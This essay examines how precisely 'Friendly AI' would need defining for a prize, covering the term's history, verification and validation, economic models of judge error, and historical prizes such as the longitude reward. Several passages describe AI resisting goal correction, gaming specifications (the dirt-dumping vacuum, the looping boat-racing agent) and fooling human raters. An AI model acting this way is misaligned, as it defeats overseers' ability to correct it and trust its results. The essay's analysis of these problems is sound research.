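# Defining "Friendly AI" precisely enough to judge a claimed solution, and why prizes depend on it

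## What Friendly AI means and who proposed a prize for it

Friendly AI is an advanced artificial intelligence whose goals are good for people and stay that way as the system learns or changes itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the term into use around 2001 at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit he had co-founded the year before. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Most researchers now talk about alignment instead, the wider problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. Since at least 2011, people worried about the problem have suggested offering a large prize for solving it. A prize needs written criteria that an outsider can use to check a claimed solution, and nobody has written them for Friendly AI yet.

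### The term and the worry behind it

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) introduced the term "Friendly AI" for "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems that are at least advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Yudkowsky began the document in September 2000 as a short companion to a longer paper. By April 18, 2001, when he announced it in the email *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), it had grown to 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of that paper. The official version followed on June 15. The definition concerns behaviour and leaves the AI's internal design mostly open, but a solution may not depend on the AI being unintelligent or believing something false, because Yudkowsky expected such solutions to fail in the long run.

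The worry was that an AI could resist correction without hating people. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a beginner's introduction on the website KurzweilAI.net, explains this with a car factory. Suppose an AI that can modify itself has one absolute goal, painting cars green, and the factory later needs red cars. The AI predicts that with a new goal its future self would paint cars red. That outcome is bad by its present goal, so it resists the change. Nobody programmed it to resist, and the same reasoning would protect any other goal the programmers had got slightly wrong. The article's remedy is an AI that holds its goals as uncertain conclusions drawn from what its programmers told it, so that it treats a correction as new information about the goal rather than an attack on it.

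This leaves open which behaviour is friendly. Yudkowsky remarked that twenty futurists would give twenty different answers, and offered a short summary, "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", which he said was meant for fellow humans and not for an AI. At that point in the book, he wrote that he had "still not answered the question". The April draft did have a section titled "The secret actual definition of Friendliness", which took up 8 of the draft's 740 kilobytes.

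According to a participant in the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on October 23, 2014, but had switched to "aligned AI" by November 20. The same participant remembered the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell suggesting the new word, but Russell denied coining it when another participant asked him. A timeline in a second thread, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, starts with the phrase "the value alignment problem" in an essay Russell published that November. According to the timeline, the shorter name became popular in 2018, when a newsletter and a research forum adopted it. The new name did not settle the meaning, since MIRI and Russell meant somewhat different things by it, and rival definitions have multiplied since.

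### Checking the system and checking the target

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do. Validation checks that the specification matches what people wanted. Most of the trouble with a Friendly AI prize arises because a system can meet its specification even when the specification doesn't match what people wanted. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, phrase the two checks as "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?"

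Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner wants a clean floor but writes the requirement as "clean up as much dirt as possible". The robot can also empty its container, so it repeatedly sucks up the dirt and dumps it back on the floor. An inspector who measures the dirt collected would have to pass this robot. Verification succeeds because the robot meets the written requirement, but validation fails because the requirement should have mentioned the state of the floor.

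Russell and colleagues describe a proof about an AI design as having the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The proof can be flawless and the system still harmful, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong set of requirements. A further proof can't rule out the second problem, because proving that ψ leads to a beneficial system would require a formal statement of "beneficial", and anyone who had one would have used it in place of ψ.

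Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) still use nearly the same pair of definitions in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a synthesis that drew on a conference of more than 100 participants, though they disclaim any wish to impose these definitions on others. They define validation as checking whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of "the user, developer, or society". The choice among those three hardly matters for a vacuum cleaner, but it matters a great deal for an AI powerful enough to reshape a society, and a prize announcement would have to specify which one applies.

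A sponsor can leave verification to a judge, but validation is harder to delegate, and most of it has to happen before the sponsor announces the prize. Otherwise, the sponsor may owe money for an entry that meets the stated criteria without doing what the sponsor wanted, like the dirt-dumping robot.

The judge should be neutral, with no stake in the result, and should decide by the published criteria rather than private opinion. *Neutral Defined*, a US government page on dispute resolution, quotes a statute that bars a neutral from having any official, financial or personal conflict of interest in the issues, unless the neutral discloses it in writing and all the parties agree to go ahead. The US law on federal prize competitions, in the text that FindLaw carries, bars judges who have a financial interest in an entrant or a family tie to one. It also requires judges to pick the winner on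 the basis that the agency announced, and PolicyRisk's *Title 15 Commerce and Trade* shows that this basis must appear in the public notice, along with the subject, the prize amount and the rules for entering. It is easy enough to find a judge with no ties to the entrants, but an announcement that said only "solve Friendly AI" would leave that judge nothing to go on except private opinion.

### A problem without tasks

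The complaint that Friendly AI lacked a defined target is slightly older than the prize idea. In 2010 Jonah Sinick argued on LessWrong, a discussion forum with close ties to the Singularity Institute, that nobody had broken Friendly AI into tasks small enough for systematic progress. Sinick borrowed a distinction between tasks and problems, in which making a peanut butter sandwich is a task for someone with the ingredients and a knife but a problem for someone without bread, who will lose time by treating it as a task. It seemed possible to break the building of a generally intelligent machine into steps, but Sinick could find no such breakdown for Friendliness, not even a first step towards getting a machine to recognise humans as beings that matter. Sinick judged the idea to be about as developed, for its size, as the physicist Freeman Dyson's proposal to enclose a star in a shell of collectors.

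One reader replied that nobody knew how to build an atomic bomb in 1939, yet six years later atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. The response was to ask whether nuclear science in 1939 really lacked a visible research programme. I think this response succeeds if the point is that physicists had a clear target, since they had been thinking about a chain reaction since 1933 and would have recognised one. More revealingly, a visiting fellow at the Institute said that the fellows had lists of hundreds of subproblems but did not know which ones needed solving or whether they had phrased them correctly.

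A year later, the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), updated that August, included "large financial prizes for solving important problems related to our core mission". The Institute would offer these prizes if annual fundraising rose by $500,000 and stayed there, along with hiring two researchers and running a summer programme for mathematically gifted students. The item gave no amount and named neither a problem nor a judge. The plan's first strategy began with an instruction to clarify the open problems, which suggests that the Institute knew it had to do this before offering prizes.

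A reader commenting on the forum post that announced the Institute's plan, *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), asked why formalising and publicising the problems did not come before any large prize. Another forum member had told this reader that mathematicians online would answer good questions for free, and that most of the effort lay in stating the questions formally. The Institute replied that such a project had begun and that Yudkowsky was taking part. Someone else then commented that formalising the open problems looked like "by far the toughest part" and proposed, half joking, that the forum should first formalise how to formalise them.

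Luke Muehlhauser, who had joined the Institute as an intern in April 2011, pushed hardest for a list of open problems in Friendly AI. *Open Problems*, a post he wrote around that time, takes three famous lists as models: the three puzzles in physics that Henri Poincaré set out and Albert Einstein took up in 1905, David Hilbert's 23 problems in mathematics, and the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Muehlhauser wanted someone to define each problem in Friendly AI with some precision, explain how it bears on the others, and direct readers to existing work. On this view, a public definition draws able people to a problem, and a reward can draw them away from other problems. A commenter objected that the Clay prizes were an awkward example, since only one of the seven problems had been solved by then and its solver had turned the money down. That is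 a fair point about money, but it is also quite a good argument for Muehlhauser's main proposal, because the precise statement of the problem was useful even though the solver didn't want the prize.

By mid-2012, Muehlhauser's *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* had budgeted two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of Muehlhauser's and $40,000 for other contributors. Some of the sample problems were close to ordinary mathematics, such as finding a version of Solomonoff induction (an idealised method of prediction that no real computer can carry out in full) for a machine that is itself part of the world it predicts. Another was to formalise "value extrapolation", which roughly means working out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Muehlhauser conceded that some of the problems would be easier to formalise than others. The harder ones concerned what is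 good for people.

Secrecy was a second obstacle. One reader of *Open Problems* doubted that the Manhattan Project would have published a list of questions whose answers let someone build a bomb. Muehlhauser hoped to publish only definitions that reduced the danger, and he argued in the 2012 proposal that much of the research agenda should stay secret, like the DNA sequence of an artificial supervirus. A prize can't work under that policy, because outsiders can't answer a question that the sponsor keeps secret.

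### The billion-dollar question

Ten years later, money for such a prize was available, but what should win it was still an open question. In February 2022 Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, a list of questions about AI that seemed both important and possible to make progress on. In one of them, he asked what alignment result or product would merit a $1 billion prize. He thought that funders would be excited to pay for such a prize if someone designed it well.

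The appendix, *detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, sets three tests for a prizeworthy result, joined by "and/or". The result might change many people's minds about how hard alignment is, it might itself improve the odds that very powerful AI turns out aligned, or pursuing it might make many researchers' work more relevant than it would otherwise have been. None of these tests requires the winner to have solved alignment. This is a retreat from paying for Friendly AI as such, and I think a sensible one. The $1 billion figure was an illustration, and Karnofsky was open to larger and smaller sums.

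Karnofsky also lists dangers besides the cost. A big prize competes for attention and is designed to pull people away from their other work, so it would be unfortunate to launch one and soon realise that a different prize would have been better. The wording would also have to prevent "spurious wins" while telling entrants clearly what to aim for. These two demands are in tension. In the vacuum cleaner example, a precise rule about dirt collected is easy to aim for but also easy to satisfy in the wrong way.

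Karnofsky admitted that a wording was far off. It bothered him that he could not easily describe even an imaginary experiment whose result would make him confident that an AI system is safe. He suggested writing down a bad experiment, explaining in detail what is wrong with it, and trying again. His first attempt trains a language model until people who spend little time on each answer rate it helpful, honest and harmless, and then checks whether people who spend more time agree. If they do, that is weak evidence that the training produced the real qualities and not just a talent for fooling hurried raters, because a model might fool careful raters too.

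That autumn a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a think tank, spent about 16 hours on whether to set up an organisation to run a heavily advertised alignment prize worth tens of millions of dollars or more. The researcher was mildly in favour, provided somebody did it especially well. The main bottleneck was "actually having a Billion Dollar Question", or failing that a set of million-dollar ones. The researcher thought the question should be one that outsiders can make progress on and whose solver can produce clear evidence of having solved it. Entrants should also know in advance what a winning proposal requires, because they would be put off if winning came down to whether five alignment researchers liked the idea. Before launch, the question should have the support of nearly all alignment researchers, appeal to the people it is meant to attract, and withstand criticism from a determined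 sceptic.

The study leaned towards engineering problems, where an entry either works or does not, and advised against an enormous prize for theory or philosophy. One example it gave of a problem that a funder had considered prizeworthy was fully explaining what happens inside a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. A judge could probably assess an entry to that prize, at least in part. But someone could win it and be no closer to saying what goals are good for people. Every later proposal has faced the same difficulty, because narrowing the question until a stranger can judge it tends to leave out the part that made Friendly AI worth a prize.

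The study also tried to estimate how much a prize would cost per hour of work it attracted. It took an existing guess that people had spent a million hours on one of the Clay problems, multiplied it by seven, and supposed that a reasonably successful alignment prize would attract one fortieth of the total, or 175,000 hours. A $1 billion prize would then cost about $5,700 an hour, and a $100 million prize that attracted the same number of hours would cost about $570. I would not rely on these figures, because the author came to doubt the comparison, since the Clay problems have a prestige among mathematicians that a new prize would lack. The finding about the missing question is better supported, as it agrees with what Karnofsky, Muehlhauser's readers and Sinick had each encountered, and it does not depend on the estimate of hours.

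Suppose a sponsor does find the question. Somebody then has to rule on the entries, and whoever takes the job will have to decide:

- What did the sponsor promise to pay for? If the published wording allows two readings, the judge has to choose between them, probably with an entrant already waiting for the money.
- Did the entrant deliver it? This is verification, and it can go wrong in both directions, by passing a flawed claim or by turning away a sound one.
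- Who delivered it? Hard problems often give way in stages, and the person who submits the last stage may owe most of the solution to others.
- Who hears a complaint? A losing entrant may dispute the ruling, or a critic may find the flaw after the sponsor has paid, and a judge who reviews his own decision is no longer a neutral party.

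## What a prize buys when its judge can be wrong

An inducement prize is a contract in which a sponsor promises to pay whoever reaches a stated goal. A judge has to decide whether an entrant has reached it, and will sometimes be wrong. Entrants know this, and it affects what they choose to work on.

### A condition that a court could check

Economists call a contract complete if it fixes the payment for every action in every state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains that real contracts almost never manage this. People can't foresee everything, and writing down even what they can foresee may cost more than it is worth. Even a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday is incomplete, because it leaves out that the buyer doesn't intend to pay for rotten peas and that neither side expects a delivery if a hurricane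 has wiped out the crop.

The gap between observable and verifiable conditions matters more for prizes. In this literature, a condition is observable if the parties can see whether it holds, and verifiable if they can also prove it, at reasonable cost, to a court or whoever else enforces the contract. An employer may know that a piece of work was careless and still be unable to prove it.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, gives the example of a company that hires a researcher to develop a new technology. It may be impossible to specify the innovation beforehand, and it may be impossible to prove afterwards how good it is or how it affected the company's profits. A contract that pays for performance needs both the specification and the proof, so economists look for a substitute, such as deciding in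 advance who will own the result. A sponsor of a Friendly AI prize has the same two difficulties, but could own the result and still not know whether it is safe.

Courts fill some gaps in contracts with implied terms. In another of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's examples, a worker is paid for each box carried across a room, and one day a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around this one, knowing that courts and custom would penalise breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. Common sense could fill some of the gaps in a prize announcement too, for instance by ruling out stolen work. It helps much less with the main question, because people have no settled custom about which goals an advanced AI should have. Even the right way to treat the vase depends on the situation, since the boxes might hold urgently needed medical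 equipment, or the vase might be sacred.

### What it is worth to be right

Suppose the judge accepts a genuine solution with probability *a* and a flawed but plausible one with probability *b*, and the prize is *V*. On average a genuine solution wins *aV* and a flawed one wins *bV*. The extra work of turning a plausible solution into a genuine one is therefore worth

*aV* − *bV* = (*a* − *b*)*V*.

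An entrant who cares only about the money will do that work if it costs less than this amount. If the judge can't tell correct claims from incorrect ones, *a* equals *b*, and being right doesn't raise the entrant's expected winnings, however large the prize.

The table applies the formula to a $1 billion prize. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| | Clear criterion | Vague criterion |
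|---|---|---|
| Chance that a genuine solution wins (*a*) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a flawed one wins (*b*) | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Average winnings, genuine solution | $900 million | $500 million |
| Average winnings, flawed solution | $50 million | $300 million |
| Value of being right, (*a* − *b*)*V* | $850 million | $200 million |

If turning a plausible solution into a genuine one costs a team $400 million, the team will do it under the clear criterion but not under the vague one. The sponsor could restore the $850 million incentive under the vague criterion by raising the prize to $4.25 billion, but a flawed entry would then win $1.275 billion on average, which would attract many flawed entries.

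The formula leaves out rival entrants and every motive except money. It also assumes that entrants know whether their own solutions work. Many wouldn't, but the incentive still affects how hard they look for mistakes before submitting.

The economics of crime contains the same expression. Rizzolli and Stanca (2009), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, consider a person who could gain *g* by stealing and would lose *f* if convicted. The court convicts an innocent person with probability ε₁ and acquits a guilty one with probability ε₂. Honesty then costs ε₁*f* on average, while theft brings in *g* and costs (1 − ε₂)*f*, so honesty pays if

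(1 − ε₁ − ε₂)*f* > *g*.

Convicting the innocent corresponds to false rejection, where the judge turns down a genuine solution, and acquitting the guilty corresponds to false acceptance, where the judge passes a flawed one. The expression in brackets is then *a* − *b*. An extra percentage point of either error reduces the incentive by the same amount, a result the authors credit to a 1986 paper by Png.

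This symmetry disappears when people dislike risk. In Rizzolli and Stanca's laboratory experiment, participants chose whether to steal from one another under various probabilities of judicial error. Both errors weakened deterrence considerably, but punishing the innocent weakened it more, largely because of risk aversion. The same reasoning applies to prizes. A team that has spent its savings on a genuine solution is poorer when the judge decides than a team that quickly produced a plausible but wrong one, so the same prize money matters more to it. If it dislikes risk, a chance of false rejection will discourage it more than an equal chance of false acceptance will encourage its rival.

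### When nearly every claim is wrong

The sponsor also needs to know how likely an accepted claim is to be genuine, which depends on how many flawed claims arrive. Suppose 200 claims arrive and only one is genuine. With the clear criterion from the table, the judge passes about ten of the 199 flawed claims (199 × 0.05 = 9.95) and has a 90% chance of passing the genuine one. An accepted claim then has only about an 8% chance of being genuine (0.9 ÷ 10.85). With the vague criterion, about 60 flawed claims would pass, and that chance would fall below 1%.

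These numbers are also only illustrative, and a real contest might attract more or fewer claims. If genuine solutions are rare, a judge who correctly rejects 95% of flawed claims can still be wrong about most of the claims he accepts. Paying the first accepted claim and closing the contest hardly helps. If the claims arrive in random order, the genuine one wins about 9% of the time. For an accepted claim to be more likely genuine than not, the judge would have to pass fewer than one in about 220 flawed claims, rather than one in 20.

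Requiring a second judge to agree would raise the 8% to about 62% if the two judges made unrelated mistakes, but it would help much less if the same clever argument fooled both. A bigger prize may make matters worse, since it is easier to attract more claims than more genuine solutions.

In most contests, a sponsor who accepts a wrong solution loses the prize money and suffers some embarrassment. An award for solving Friendly AI would also look like certification that the winning system is safe. A company might deploy it, regulators might relax, and researchers who could have found the flaw might move on. If the flaw makes the AI resist having its goals changed, as in Yudkowsky's car factory example, people may not be able to undo the mistake.

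A false rejection is usually easier to recover from than a false acceptance, because the solver can publish the work or appeal. But it can still do harm, since someone else may deploy a worse system in the meantime.

All this argues for a strict judge, but strictness has a drawback. In Rizzolli and Stanca's account of courts, the evidence about guilty and innocent people overlaps, so a higher standard of proof acquits more of both. Only better fact-finding reduces both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. For a given quality of evidence, they say the sum of the two errors is lowest under the "preponderance of evidence" standard, which requires only that guilt be more likely than not. Since *a* − *b* is one minus that sum, the standard that gives entrants the strongest incentive is fairly lenient.

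A sponsor worried about deployment would want much stricter judging. If that lowered *a* to 0.6 and *b* to 0.01, the value of being right would fall from $850 million to $590 million, and an accepted claim in the pool of 200 would still be genuine only about 23% of the time.

One option is to award the prize by one standard but require much more evidence before certifying the system for deployment. This seems sensible, but it works only if the people deploying the system respect the difference.

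### Entrants who study the criterion

The probability *b* also depends on what entrants do once they know the rules. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target." This risk arises whenever a judge relies on a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for the real goal.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe several rewards that encourage the wrong behavior. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. An auto repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to mislead customers about which repairs their cars need. When OpenAI rewarded an AI for points in a boat-racing game, the AI learned to score highly by circling the targets without ever finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell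 and Hadfield conclude from work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that rewarding the measurable part of a job can pull effort away from the rest, so it can be better to reward that part weakly or not at all, for example by paying teachers a fixed salary.

A sponsor who estimates *b* from honest mistakes will therefore underestimate it. If the judge passes 5% of honestly mistaken claims but 40% of claims designed to get past the judge, then with *a* at 0.9 and a $1 billion prize, the value of being right drops from $850 million to $500 million. Publishing an exact criterion makes such claims easier to design, as in the robot vacuum cleaner example.

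Adding a second condition that is harder to game can help. Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, describes a $30 million contest for an efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on technical specifications, but most of the money depended on selling 250,000 units, and the company never collected. The sales condition kept the sponsors from paying for a refrigerator that customers didn't want. The sponsor of a Friendly AI prize might similarly withhold the money until the system has behaved well in use for some years. That would protect the sponsor's money, but it wouldn't protect people from the system during those years.

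### Sponsors who would rather keep the money

A sponsor who owes nothing if the prize condition isn't met has a reason to say it wasn't met, and a vague condition makes this easier. Ding and Wolfstetter (2009), in *Prizes and Lemons*, mention the British longitude prize of 1714, where astronomers dominated the committee and tried to withhold the money from the clockmaker John Harrison. If entrants expect a sponsor to honour only 70% of the judge's acceptances, the $850 million incentive falls to $595 million. An entrant could sue, but would have to prove in court that the condition was met, which is impossible if the condition can't be verified.

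Sponsors can bind themselves to pay a prize when its condition is verifiable. Williams describes advance market commitments, legal contracts in which sponsors guarantee to top up the price of a future vaccine by perhaps $15 a treatment. They owe the money if the vaccine meets a technical specification and poor countries choose to buy it. A court could check both conditions, whereas the same kind of contract would bind sponsors much less if it promised payment for "good goals".

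Entrants can walk away too, and Ding and Wolfstetter worry mainly that the best ones will. An innovator whose work is worth far more than the prize may skip the contest and bargain separately, leaving the sponsor with the inferior entries, or "lemons". John Wesley Hyatt, for example, invented celluloid while trying to win a $10,000 prize for a substitute for ivory in billiard balls, but he patented it instead of claiming the prize. A reliable way of building trustworthy AI might well be worth more than $1 billion to its owner. If so, the judge would see fewer genuine solutions than the sponsor hoped for, which would lower the base rate of genuine solutions among the claims even further.

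### Fixed goals and fixed deadlines

Economists call a contest an innovation race if the sponsor fixes the goal and lets the date vary, and a research tournament if the sponsor fixes the date and lets the quality vary. A race needs a precise goal. The American Economic Association's *Incentivizing innovation* (2020) describes how Netflix offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in the accuracy of its film recommendations. Somebody achieved it, but Netflix then decided that the gain didn't justify the engineering work needed to use it. The judge had applied the criterion correctly, but meeting the criterion didn't ensure a result worth using, which is a failure of validation.

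Races also encourage haste. *Race to the Bottom*, by Hill and Stein, models scientists who weigh the benefit of more careful work against the risk that a rival publishes first. In the model, the most promising projects attract the most competitors, so they are the most rushed and have the lowest quality. In a race for Friendly AI, this would give the judge more half-checked claims to sort through.

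The goal may also be impossible. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies contests in which nobody knows at the start whether the innovation is possible. In its simplest example, two contestants work for up to two periods. If the sponsor announces successes immediately and gives the whole prize to the first contestant to succeed, then after a first period without success, each contestant knows the other has failed too, and both may give up.

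The sponsor can instead keep results secret and split the prize among everyone who succeeds by the end. A contestant who has failed so far then knows that the rival may have succeeded, which would mean that the innovation is possible and half the prize is still available. Under some conditions, including that the innovation is valuable enough, this contest does better than the public race. However, the model assumes that both the contestant and the sponsor recognise a success when it happens.

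A fixed deadline lets the organiser be vaguer about the goal, but the organiser has to guess the right date. If it is too early, nobody finishes, and if it is too late, a finished solution sits unused. The economists Jean-Michel Benkert and Igor Letina have proposed a compromise, described by the American Economic Association, in which the organiser pays contestants a little in each period and decides each time whether to stop and award the final prize. If an entry meets the original criteria but turns out to be useless, the organiser can let the contest run on. Each extra period costs the organiser money, which gives it a reason to stop when a good entry arrives. If the payments are too generous, though, contestants may hide a finished solution to keep collecting them.

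### Paying the best entry

Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, notes that contracting for research often fails because sponsors can't observe the effort and courts can't verify the outcome. In a tournament, the sponsor promises a fixed sum to whichever entry is best. The sponsor has to pay someone that sum, so it saves nothing by calling a good entry bad, and a court needs to check only that it paid.

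Suppose two equally able entrants each make one attempt, at cost *c*. Each wins half the time, so both will enter only if the prize is at least 2*c*. With ten entrants, the prize would have to be at least 10*c*, because each would win only a tenth of the time. In Taylor's full model, entrants can make repeated attempts and submit their best result. Each makes less effort as the number of entrants rises, so the sponsor does better to limit entry.

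*Acquisition Reform* (Fullerton, Linster and colleagues, 1999) tested this model on 103 students. They paid for each random number they drew between 0 and 999, and the highest number in a group won the prize. Theory predicts that contestants will keep paying until they draw a number they consider good enough. Most students did roughly that, though they differed over what was good enough, and total effort came close to the prediction. In long contests with many entrants, they sometimes spent too much. The result is encouraging about incentives, but the judging in this experiment could not go wrong, because it only required comparing numbers.

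Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, let entrants compete on price as well. They find that, in a large class of contests, the sponsor does best to invite just two suppliers. Each develops an innovation and then bids the prize it wants. The sponsor picks the better bargain, and nobody has to prove to a court how good either innovation is. If one supplier is more efficient, the best design handicaps it to keep the contest close.

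The sponsor of a tournament gives up any assurance that the winner has solved the problem. If every entry is flawed, the least flawed one wins, and for Friendly AI that entry could still be dangerous. A tournament also removes only the need to convince a court, so the sponsor still has to see which entry is better. In Ding and Wolfstetter's model, the sponsor learns the value of an innovation once the innovator submits it. With Friendly AI, the sponsor may be as unsure as everyone else, and a tournament would then reward whichever entry looked best.

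### Buying attention and talent

Some people would reply that a prize can be worthwhile without certifying anything, because it can draw able people to a neglected problem. Burstein and Murray (2014), in *Governing Innovation Prizes*, describe prizes as institutions that organise collective work towards a technological goal, even while much about the goal remains uncertain. If that is the main benefit, loose criteria may be good enough.

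Challenge Works (2026), which has run more than 100 prizes and so has an interest in showing that they work, reports that prizes often do most of their good through new networks, public awareness and policy changes, even when nobody reaches the technical goal. Teams competing for the $10 million Ansari X Prize, for private spaceflight, together invested over $100 million. But that prize had a very exact target, so it isn't evidence that a vague one would have drawn as much money. Challenge Works also explains that teams often spend so much because they want a seal of quality that will bring them later work and investment. A seal is worth less if the judge often gives it to the wrong entry, so a vague criterion may also make a prize less attractive to teams.

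Prizes that recognise past work provide better evidence for loose criteria. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) studied 405 scientific prizes and found that in the five to ten years after a topic's researchers won one, the topic had about 40% more publications and 37% more newcomers than comparable topics. Sponsors of such prizes don't have to define a solution in advance. But the study measured activity, and a field can produce far more papers without getting closer to solving its hardest problem.

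The evidence for inducement prizes is thinner. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) studied a century of contests run by the Royal Agricultural Society of England and found that one extra medal was associated with about 8% more patents. Sigurdson (2021) found that scientists who took part in a 2005 US government contest for driverless vehicles later had 31% more co-authors a year than comparable scientists who hadn't. Both results suggest that contests change what people work on or whom they work with, though farm machinery and driverless cars are much easier to judge than Friendly AI.

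Williams calls the evidence base "very small" and explains that it is hard to improve because measuring what a prize achieved requires estimating what would have happened without it. Lists of past prizes don't provide that estimate, and they may favour the successes. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022), which its compilers call incomplete, marks most of its entries as awarded and doesn't include the refrigerator contest.

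The case for loose criteria is therefore reasonable if the sponsor wants more people working on alignment, but much weaker if it wants to know whether any of them has succeeded. Even for recruitment, criteria can be too loose. Challenge Works warns that entrants may leave if the organisers keep changing the rules and the judging starts to look subjective. Those who stay can work out that a plausible but flawed entry to a $1 billion contest is worth $300 million under the vague criterion in the table.

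## How engineering prizes stated their targets

Some sponsors have written criteria that left their judges very little to decide. Their targets can be compared on four things that a sponsor has to state: the quantity to measure, the threshold, the test conditions, and who runs the test. The last column of the table lists something each sponsor left open. This gap led to a long fight over the money only in the longitude contest.

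| Prize | Quantity | Threshold | Test conditions | Tester | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude (1714) | Error in a ship's longitude | 60, 40 or 30 nautical miles | A voyage from Britain to the West Indies | Commissioners appointed by Parliament | What "practicable and useful" meant |
| Kremer (1959) | Completion of a flight course | A figure eight around two markers half a mile apart | Human power only, in light wind | Royal Aeronautical Society | Whether the aircraft had any use |
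| Ansari X Prize (1996) | Altitude | 100 km, twice within two weeks | The same privately built craft, able to carry three people | X Prize Foundation | The price and safety of later flights |
| Netflix (2006) | Error in predicted film ratings | 10% below Netflix's own system | Ratings hidden from the entrants | Netflix | The cost of running the winning system |
| ARC Prize (2025) | Share of puzzles solved | 85% | Hidden puzzles, no internet, a cost limit | ARC Prize | What a high score shows about intelligence |

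### The longitude reward

A navigator in 1714 could find latitude from the height of the sun or a star, but longitude, the position east or west, was largely guesswork. The earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so every four minutes of difference between local time and London time equals one degree of longitude from London. Navigators could get local time from the sun, but London time was hard to know after six weeks at sea.

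Parliament offered £10,000 for a method of finding longitude accurate to one degree of a great circle, or 60 geographical miles (reward clause transcribed in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 3*). The reward rose to £15,000 for accuracy within two thirds of that distance and £20,000 for half of it. Half a degree of longitude is two minutes of time, so a clock could drift by just under three seconds a day on a six-week voyage and earn the £20,000. No clock then kept time that well on a rolling ship, though good pendulum clocks did on land.

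*The Longitude Reward* explains that the money was due in two halves. The first was due when a majority of the Commissioners agreed that the method worked for ships up to 80 miles from shore. The second was due once the method had stayed within the limits on a voyage from Great Britain to the West Indies. If a method missed the limits but still seemed useful, the Commissioners could pay whatever they thought appropriate.

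Much of this was well designed. Parliament specified the accuracy required without requiring a clock, so astronomers and clockmakers could compete under one rule, and the lower bands let the Commissioners reward partial success. But the Act also required a method that was "practicable and useful at sea", a phrase that Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude* singles out, and Parliament set no numerical standard for that requirement.

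### Harrison's watch

John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, spent about 25 years on three large sea clocks, with advances from the Commissioners (later known as the Board of Longitude). He then switched to a watch the size of a small saucer, now called H4, and finished it in 1759. His son William sailed with it for Jamaica in November 1761. When they arrived in January, the watch was about five seconds slow, an error of little more than one nautical mile.

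The Board had good reasons for not accepting this. Any watch gains or loses a little each day, and a navigator can correct for that if the rate is steady. But somebody has to declare the rate before the voyage, or the owner can later pick whichever rate makes the final error vanish. The Harrisons had not declared theirs. Also, no one knew Jamaica's longitude accurately enough to check the result. The Board granted £2,500 but withheld £1,000 of it until a second trial.

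William sailed for Barbados in March 1764, this time leaving behind a statement of the watch's rate. Two astronomers, Nevil Maskelyne and Charles Green, had gone ahead to establish the island's longitude from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, which observers everywhere on earth see at the same moment. After about 47 days the watch was wrong by 39.2 seconds, or just under ten nautical miles, which was within the 30-mile limit for the full £20,000.

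In February 1765 the Board agreed that the watch had kept time well enough, but it didn't recommend paying the full reward. Parliament passed a new Act that spring. Harrison would receive the first £10,000, less the £2,500 he already had, once he had explained how the watch worked and handed over his timekeepers. He would get the other £10,000 when further watches of the same kind had proved as good. The Act also let the Commissioners put people with longitude schemes under oath, a power that Cambridge Digital Library says was aimed especially at Harrison. He explained the watch that August to a panel that included three watchmakers, and the Board paid him £7,500.

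Harrison and the Board disagreed over whether requiring copies of H4 changed the rules or only interpreted them. Harrison thought that the voyage was the test and that he had passed it. The Board argued that a navy with hundreds of ships needs a method other people can use. Harrison was in his seventies, H4 had taken him years, and nobody knew whether another craftsman could copy it. A watch that only its inventor can build is arguably not "useful at sea" in the sense Parliament cared about. The Board was probably right about what Parliament wanted, but Harrison had worked for decades under terms that didn't mention copies. Parliament could easily have written a requirement for two watches by different makers into the 1714 terms.

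Maskelyne's conflict of interest made things worse. He was the leading British advocate of the rival method, in which the navigator measures the moon's distance from a star and looks up the London time in tables. He had tested it on the way to Barbados, where William Harrison objected to his judging the watch. In February 1765 Maskelyne became Astronomer Royal, a post that carried a seat on the Board. His stake seems to have been mostly his reputation, since the reward for the lunar tables went to the widow of Tobias Mayer, the German astronomer who had compiled them. Even so, the American rule for neutral parties would have required Harrison's consent, which he was very unlikely to give.

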